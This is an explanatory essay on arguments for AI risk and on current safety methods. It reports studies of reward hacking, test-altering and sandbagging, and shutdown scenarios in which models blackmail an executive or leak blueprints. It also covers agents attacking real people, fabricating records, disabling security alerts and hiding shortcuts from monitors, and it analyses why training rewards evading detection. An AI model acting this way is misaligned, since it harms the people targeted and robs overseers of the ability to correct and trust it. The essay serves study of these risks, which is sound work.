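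Alex Turner, the theorem's lead author, now criticises it. He has written that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems because he thought of systems trained by reinforcement learning as reward maximisers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) sees too little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without someone directing them toward large-scale tasks. He remains concerned about agents that people build on purpose.

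The shutdown arithmetic and the theorem both assume a system that already has a goal and pursues it consistently. Whether trained systems do this is an empirical question.

### When a system learns the wrong goal

The clearest early experiments on goal misgeneralisation come from a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. The term describes a system that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

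The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish them. This resembles the classifier that detects cows by looking for grass. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This remedy is easy if the designers know which wrong goal to rule out, but most real tasks have many more possible wrong goals than a game about a coin.

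In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but collecting them had become part of what the agent pursued.

The experiments show that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the intended goal, which makes the first premise of the argument much more plausible. They don't demonstrate dangerous planning, because the agents were networks that reacted to the screen without searching ahead.

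### Cheating the score

Reward hacking is the opposite problem, in which the reward is flawed and the system exploits the flaw. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that earned points in a boat-racing game by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but its scores were about 20% higher than those of human players.

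In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's language model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it. Newer models still cheat, so METR rejected some of their apparent successes on long tasks.

The method DeepSeek used to train R1 could reinforce cheating. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Seven honest attempts fail, and the eighth passes by altering the tests. Only the eighth earns a reward, so its advantage, a measure of its reward relative to the group's, is +2.65, the largest possible with eight attempts, and training makes the cheating more likely. An undetected cheat therefore gets the strongest reinforcement on the hardest problems, where honest successes are rarest.

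Reward hacking supports two of the premises, because people specified the goal badly and the models were capable enough to find the flaws. A more capable planner can find subtler flaws, so better models don't automatically cheat less. But altering a test is very different from resisting shutdown. A model can cheat on one task without having any aim that lasts beyond that task, and reviewers caught the cases that METR counted.

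### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested directly for resistance to shutdown. In the test, a language model plays Alex, an assistant that reads and sends email at a fictional company and is instructed to serve American interests. From the emails, it learns that the company is moving away from that goal and that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shares the company's new aims. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair.

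Researchers ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models and counted how often each one tried to blackmail Kyle. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Replacement with opposing goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
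| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. This control is the best part of the design because it shows that the models did not just use any damaging secret they came across. In a separate test, the company guaranteed it would not replace the model but abandoned the model's assigned goal. Each of the 16 models sometimes sent confidential blueprints to a rival company that claimed to share the goal.

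GPT-4.1 behaved much as the shutdown arithmetic predicts. It often resisted replacement by a system that would undo its work, and hardly ever resisted one that would continue it. The results for Claude Opus 4 fit less well, because it sometimes resisted an equally committed successor, which a planner that valued only the work would have no reason to do. In some runs, models distrusted the emails about the successor, and in others they made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes, including a tendency toward self-preservation and faulty reasoning about what would be good for the company. Models may also be imitating stories about threatened machines, which are common in their training text.

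Critics reasonably call the set-up artificial. The emails imply that employees have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board is out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. The researchers deliberately closed off the honest alternatives to make one kind of misbehaviour easy to count. They also repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two of the Claude models more likely to misbehave. A 96% rate under these conditions does not show how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office, and Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the results.

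Blackmail rates also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It said it was in a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It said the situation was real in 21.4% and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It gave no verdict in the rest, so the overall rate was between 16% and 30%, far below the rates in the table. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37%.

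Sensitivity of this size supports the critics' view that the scenario produced much of the behaviour. But it counts against one version of their complaint, that the model was merely playing along with an obvious test, because the model misbehaved much more when it wrote that the situation was real. Neither side can rely heavily on this result, since a model's written judgement may not match whatever drives its behaviour.

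All of these models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is better evidence that models trained to refuse harmful requests could work out a harmful plan from a harmless goal and carry it out in several steps, without anyone asking for harm.

### Do planners have lasting goals?

One objection to the argument for danger is that a system can plan without having a lasting goal. MAI-DxO can plan a long series of tests, but it stops once it has a diagnosis and has no further aim that a shutdown would interfere with.

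Claude's work on cryptography is also evidence for this objection. Besides attacking HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview worked on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encryption. At first it would not work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. Later it tried to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher had to remind it of the target. An agent that maximised its chance of reaching a goal would not need that reminder. Claude's work on the zeta function also took repeated encouragement.

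A deeper objection is that trained models may not maximise anything. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, but the resulting network need not represent reward or choose actions to increase it. It may instead learn habits, roles and rules, such as "explain your reasoning" or "don't lie", that don't rank possible futures. The shutdown arithmetic would not apply to such a system. This is an important weakness in arguments that begin with an optimal agent, and it is largely why Turner changed his mind. It is less reassuring about wrong goals, since the CoinRun agent failed because it didn't maximise its reward.

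A weaker form of the argument for danger can survive both objections. A goal has to last only as long as the task, and tasks are getting longer. The harness can also carry a goal from one session to the next in written notes. Companies have a commercial reason to make agents more persistent, because an assistant that keeps giving up or changing the subject is not very useful. A system can also infer that being stopped would prevent it from finishing its current task, even if it isn't maximising anything across its whole existence.

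Some proposed successors to language models would fit the argument better than language models do. LeCun's agent is an optimiser by design, so its safety depends heavily on what its cost module leaves out. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would pursue measured rewards for months or years. If the next breakthrough takes either form, evidence that today's models lose track of information and abandon tasks easily will no longer be reassuring.

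### Correcting the system in time

A wrong goal is manageable if people notice it and can change it. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors argue that people might not be able to change the goal of an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would recognise that people can withhold its reward, so it would have an incentive to take control of the reward and keep people from interfering.

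Testing might not reveal this in advance, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. A test realistic enough to fool it would have to give it real opportunities, which could make the test itself dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents beyond a certain level of capability.

The claim about incentives depends on the agent planning for reward, and many researchers doubt that trained systems will do this. The point about testing requires only that a system behave differently in tests than in real use, for whatever reason, and Claude Opus 4's behaviour varied a great deal with what it said about its situation.

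People can also be too slow to check a system's work, even when it isn't deceiving them. Claude took about a week to discover its attack on the weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The delay did no harm because the result was a paper. An agent that acted on its conclusions would have had three weeks or more to do so before anyone knew whether they were right.

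In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave rough probabilities for the steps in a six-step version of the whole argument. Each probability covers the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable agents that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
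| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

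Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress since 2021 makes an increase reasonable. If we treat the first two steps as certain and keep his other estimates, the product is about 10%. Those other estimates are personal judgements. Someone who started from his original figures but put 10% instead of 40% on both the third and fifth steps would get a total of about 0.3%.

The table shows where people disagree. The experiments with coins, cheating and blackmail are evidence about how hard it is to give a system the intended goal and whether it will do damage when the goal is wrong. They don't test whether a local failure could grow into a permanent loss of control, which depends on how powerful the systems become and how well people can monitor and restrain them.

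## What the shift does to methods for keeping AI safe

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. If a classifier mislabels 5% of 10,000 held-out photographs, its error rate on other photographs of the same kind is very probably between 4.5% and 5.5%. A distribution shift can make this estimate useless, as happened with the tumour detectors at an unfamiliar hospital, but the classifier does not cause the shift.

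An agent's own mistakes can lead it into situations it wasn't trained on. For example, a network that learns to drive by imitating careful drivers might steer slightly too far left. Its camera then shows the road from an angle that the drivers never recorded, so the network is more likely to make another mistake. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if an imitator has a probability ε of a mistake at each step in the situations it learned from, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with εT² instead of εT. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, that is an average of up to one mistake per journey instead of one per hundred journeys. Evaluators therefore have to let an agent act, in a simulation or under supervision, and watch where its actions lead.

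Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If an agent does no harm in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in trials as in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, which gives evaluators reason to doubt that assumption. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine models read 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and judged which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Newer models are better at this, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026).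 They notice invented data, tools that give inconsistent replies, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, so a test that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six OpenAI models all responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming agent. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of the worry that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57–84% of test attempts and 5–24% of real ones.

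The models' success depended on which test they thought they were taking. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified a test of whether they respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because a model that takes a warning for a planted trick will ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the prompt, telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate a lot and naming the wrong one lowered it a lot. The real cases matched the test only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the prompt experiment doesn't depend on that match.

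*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that found the more familiar pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The sentence both reveals the test and hints at the objective, so this finding is compatible with the OpenAI result.

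Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press a person into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the institute then restarted the model from a summary of its actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked as often as before. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

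This one-sidedness suggests that the belief about being in a test was partly a rationalisation for finishing the task, a problem that more realistic tests would not fix.

Training can also make a model behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, even if the model has no plan to deceive. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models received harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely in test-like situations and unsafely in realistic ones. This shortcut resembles recognising cows by the grass around them, but it also makes the safety test misleading.

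A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is also uncertain evidence, because a model could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company now builds some tests from real internal transcripts. OpenAI also monitors models in real use and has other AI agents search for failures. These searches found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records, Infobae reports. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it can reveal a failure after the harm has occurred.

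### Reading the reasoning

Unlike an image classifier, which outputs only a label, a reasoning model writes out steps that it then uses. A monitor, usually another language model, can read these steps and flag a harmful plan before the agent carries it out.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. The first is necessity. When a task takes a long enough series of dependent steps, the model has to work through them in text, as with the hundred swaps of cups. The second is propensity, the tendency of models to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. For example, some have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their tests. Necessity is the more reliable basis for safety, because further training can remove the propensity.

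Experiments with hints support this distinction. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). But a model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing out any steps. Dhoot tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but hardly ever did so when using the hint required a calculation.

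However, models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research asked models to answer at once questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to find the age, 86, and then the element, radon, without writing anything. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. Planning a cyberattack takes far more steps, but a harmful act that takes one bad decision, such as approving a transfer, may need no written reasoning.

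### How training can hide the reasoning

Developers can easily damage this method. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement.

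This happens because of how the reward is calculated. Suppose an honest attempt at a very hard task fails and scores 0, while a shortcut scores 1. If the model loses 1 point for writing about the shortcut, taking it and writing about it also scores 0, and only taking it without mentioning it still scores 1. Training then makes the model more likely to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies a similar analysis to monitors of any kind. Breaking a rule pays whenever

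gain from the violation > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a violation adds 5 to the reward, the penalty for being caught is 20, and the monitor catches 20% of violations. The expected penalty is 4, so breaking the rule raises the expected reward. A monitor that catches 40% raises the expected penalty to 8, which makes following the rule the better option until training produces a kind of violation that the monitor catches only 10% of the time. More training can therefore make a model less safe by improving its ability to avoid detection. Such training also rewards the model for treating a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as information about what people want.

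This is a good argument against using the same monitor both to train a model and to check it. Google avoids training directly against its monitors, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. That removes the direct pressure on models to evade the monitors, but some indirect pressure remains. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers reward good-looking answers, the model's reasoning may change too, because the same weights produce both. Developers also tend to keep the training methods whose models score best on the monitor, which selects for hidden misbehaviour over many training runs.

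A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor that reads it. In a simulation by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch violations that the actions alone did not reveal. A sensible arrangement would be to run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the reasoning, and to investigate any alarm from either.

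Companies that serve millions of people also have a financial reason to choose models that are harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. OpenAI researchers who compared the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing detailed steps, according to Inc. Russia. The researchers also found that models with more control over what they wrote were no better at evading monitors, so models can become harder to monitor without being deceptive.

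The necessity argument would no longer apply to designs that reason in internal activity, such as Coconut, because no long calculation would have to go through text. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that any safety case based on such monitoring requires either that leading systems keep resembling language models with readable reasoning, or that a second model translates the internal steps into text. Developers would also have to show that a model can't do anything catastrophic without writing out its reasoning. For that they would need measurements such as GPT-5.5's three-minute time horizon without a chain of thought.

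Developers can at least watch for signs that a model's written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score the reasoning on whether a reader can follow it and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A fall in either score would be a warning, though a high score can't show that the model wrote down its real reasons.

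### Training a model to reason about principles

To make a classifier follow a new rule, developers normally have to label new examples and retrain it. They can instead give a system that reasons the rule in writing. For example, OpenAI has released a content classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, that takes a written policy along with the text to be labelled and reasons about whether the policy covers that text. If a website changes its rules on selling second-hand knives, it can edit the policy the same day instead of retraining the classifier.

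Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to a model's own conduct. Earlier safety training mostly showed a model which replies people preferred, so the model had to infer the rules from examples and could pick up a shortcut. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules themselves:

1. The model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes out reasoning that applies the policy before it answers.
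2. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and developers discard the poor ones.
3. Developers train the model on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy. The grader can't see the chain of thought at this stage, which avoids the kind of pressure that caused Google's problem.

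The method helps most with requests that don't resemble the training examples. In one example from the paper, a user wrote a harmful request in a simple cipher. The model decoded it, recalled the relevant policy and refused. A filter trained to spot suspicious words would have found none in the encoded text.

OpenAI and Apollo Research later used the method to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across their 2025 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of this improvement may not carry over to real use, because the trained models also recognised tests more often, and recognising a test made them behave better.

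Later training can also weaken the effect. In one test of sandbagging, a version of o4-mini with this training never sandbagged in 600 attempts. After further training on capabilities, it sandbagged in 14 of 600, and its reasoning in those 14 never mentioned the principles it had learned. Much of that reasoning was about how it would be graded.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to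 teach models why the principles matter.

One of OpenAI's own incidents shows the need for this. Infobae reports that a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. No list of rules could cover every such misunderstanding, but a model that reasoned about what the user wanted would probably have left the alerts on.

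Relying on judgement also has a weakness, because a model can reason its way to the convenient answer. Mythos 5 sometimes recognised that its attack would do harm and continued anyway, so in those cases it understood the principle but did not follow it. Anthropic faced a related difficulty after its blackmail experiments. It writes on its *Alignment Science Blog* that it clearly had to improve its safety training, but did not know at first which changes would work beyond the scenarios where it had already caught the problem.

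### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. They can find that an image classifier relies on grass or texture to identify objects. With a planner, they could find what the system is aiming for, even if it writes something different. As a small example, researchers found the word "rabbit" in Claude's internal activity as a planned rhyme while it was writing a couplet.

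On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities, moving away from trying to explain networks completely and toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Complete explanations have proved difficult to achieve. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already monitors models in use with systems based on them. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

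The change suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect a full explanation in time for it to matter. A partial tool can still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of other methods. If one monitor reads a model's written reasoning and misses 20% of harmful plans, and another reads its internal activity and misses 30%, only 6% get past both when their failures are independent. The second monitor adds nothing if it misses every plan the first one misses. Two monitors built from the same family of language models may well share blind spots, and so may a model and its monitor.

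Translations of a model's activity could also have the problem Google had with written reasoning. If developers train a model to produce innocent-looking translations, it may learn to represent its plans in a way the translator misses.

### Would these methods survive a new paradigm?

Most of these methods rely on properties of language models that some proposed successors would not have. For example, a world-model planner such as LeCun's agent doesn't have to use words.

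| Method | What it relies on | For a planner that doesn't use words |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests that resemble real use | Still possible, but physical tests are slow and can be dangerous |
| Reading the reasoning | Steps in readable text | Lost, unless a second network can translate the predictions |
| Written principles | A model that understands them | Someone has to turn each principle into a cost |
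| Looking inside | Knowing what the activity represents | Researchers have to work this out again for the new design |

Adam Marblestone thinks the world was lucky that the first widely useful AI learned from human writing. He told Transformer that a model trained on a vast sample of human thought picks up roughly normal human values, so it starts "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learns only from its own experience has no such starting point. It may pursue its score by whatever means it finds, as OpenAI's boat did when it circled the lagoon. Marblestone warns that AI modelled more closely on the brain might be quite dangerous.

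Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found some evidence that these traits come from human data. Most of the safety-related traits it examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples. Reinforcement learning seemed to contribute little. The finding is informal and covers one family of models.

Human writing also contains threats, lies and stories about people who refuse to die. Bengio suspects that models resist replacement partly because they absorb human goals, including self-preservation, in pretraining. Language models now learn increasingly from automatically graded tasks, so the safety benefit of learning from human writing may be shrinking even within the present paradigm.

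Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment on how much damage such tasks can do. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This "Hacker Opus" cheated freely on graded tasks. In other situations it behaved no worse than the normal model, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it could be led to do these things when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The model kept the values from its earlier training in conversation, but acted against them when it expected a score. That is encouraging for a chatbot, but much less so for an agent that spends its time on measurable goals.

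### Byrnes on brain-like systems

The researcher Steven Byrnes made a more pessimistic version of Marblestone's argument in "Foom & Doom", a pair of 2025 essays. He expects language models to give way to a brain-like design that learns continuously and plans with a world model. He argues that language models get their habits from imitating people. A brain-like system would also learn facts about people, but it would use them to pursue whatever goals its reward had trained into it, so it could understand kindness without being kind. He expects such a system to become ruthless, and to deceive people when that is useful, under nearly any reward that programmers now know how to write.

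Byrnes also expects little warning. If the missing idea is fairly simple, a small group could go from an unimpressive prototype to a system far beyond human ability without much more research or computing power. Safety methods refined over years on language models might then be of little use, and developers would have hardly any time to create new ones.

The argument is strong if the next design learns its goals from reward alone, but developers have good reasons not to build it that way. A hybrid that keeps pretraining on human data would probably be easier to train and closer to human values. The prediction of a sudden jump is also speculative. RoboJEPA's abilities appeared one after another as its developers added computing power, though it is only one design and is currently weak.

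People show that learning from reward doesn't have to produce ruthlessness. Byrnes agrees, and attributes human kindness largely to social instincts built into the brain's reward system. He has spent years trying to work out how those instincts operate so that engineers could copy them. Until someone succeeds, AI developers can't use this approach as a safeguard.

### LeCun on built-in constraints

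LeCun draws the opposite conclusion about planners. He considers language models hard to make safe, because developers can only train them to make bad outputs less likely. His agent would instead choose the plan with the lowest cost among those that satisfy fixed constraints. In simplified form, it minimises

C(s₁, …, s_H) subject to g(s_t) ≤ 0 for every step t

where s₁ to s_H are the states the world model predicts, C is the cost, and g is positive in any state that designers have forbidden. For a kitchen robot, g could be positive whenever a blade moves quickly within a metre of a person. No prompt could talk the robot out of this, because the constraint is part of how it chooses actions.

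This is an advantage over a model that has only learned to avoid such actions. But the constraint applies to predicted states, so it works only if the encoder detects the person and the world model correctly predicts where the blade will go. Search also tends to find the plans for which these predictions are wrong. The planner for V-JEPA 2 considers 8,000 candidates per decision. If 1,000 of them are dangerous but score better on the planner's objective than any safe plan, and the constraint misses 1% of dangerous plans, about ten will get through and the planner will choose one of them.

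Physical constraints are also easier to write than constraints like "don't mislead the patient" and "don't make yourself hard to switch off", which have no obvious formula in terms of predicted states. In a 2023 critique of LeCun's plan, Byrnes argued that it leaves this problem unsolved, because nobody has specified an intrinsic cost that would make the agent pursue what people want. LeCun usually replies that engineers will improve the constraints gradually, as they did with jet engines. That is plausible for a robot whose failures people can see and correct, but less convincing for a planner that can predict and avoid those corrections.

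### Useful reasoning without a single agent

Some researchers would rather not build a general goal-directed agent at all. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes getting the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services instead. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third check the designs. Each would have a limited task, limited resources and a stopping point. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any one system having long-term goals of its own.

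MAI-DxO, which stops once it has a diagnosis, is close to what Drexler proposed. His proposal also offers more chances to check the work, because one service can examine another's output and people can replace either. If a circuit-design service starts producing strange layouts, its owners can replace it without also replacing the system that runs their email.

The main difficulty is economic. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that people who start with a tool will want to turn it into an agent, because a system that chooses its own actions gets more done than one that waits for approval. He has largely been right, and companies now compete to build agents that can finish longer tasks. A group of limited services could also behave like a single agent if one of them assigns work to the rest. Drexler's argument shows that very capable AI doesn't have to be one agent, but it gives companies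 no strong reason to choose the slower arrangement.

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, separates understanding the world from acting in it. Bengio compares today's models to actors because they are trained first to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people act as they do. If a job applicant tells an interviewer "I agree with you", the training data would record that the applicant said this, which is true even if the applicant didn't mean it. The system would then assign a probability to each possible explanation, such as that the applicant sincerely agrees or wants the job.

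Such a system could help scientists form hypotheses. It could also act as a guard on an AI agent, by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a threshold. The system must predict well to do this, but it doesn't need goals. Bengio thinks it unwise to use the strongest agents as guards, because a guard with its own goals could deceive the people relying on it.

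A threshold has to be much stricter than it might seem, because small risks add up over many actions. If the guard allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and an agent takes 1,000 actions just below that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10%. The estimates also have to be reliable for actions nobody has taken before, where there is the least evidence.

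Bengio himself says it isn't obvious that anyone can build a strong predictor without a hidden agent inside it. Training might produce internal goals anyway, or the predictor might need to choose experiments to learn, which is already a form of action. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. Bengio acknowledges the danger that safety would then depend on who controls the predictor.

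If Scientist AI is used only as a guard, though, companies could keep their agents, so it avoids the economic objection to Drexler's services. It would be valuable even if it were only less likely to share an agent's blind spots than another copy of the same model.

### Doubts inside the laboratories

The limits of current safety methods now matter in practice for the companies with the strongest models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models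 for internal use only.

The report is evidence of what some well-informed employees believe, and employees with doubts may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But these employees have seen models and test results that outsiders have not, and their concern fits the published evidence on test recognition and monitoring.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An agent that does a growing share of a laboratory's research can access code, computers and training runs even if the laboratory never sells it.
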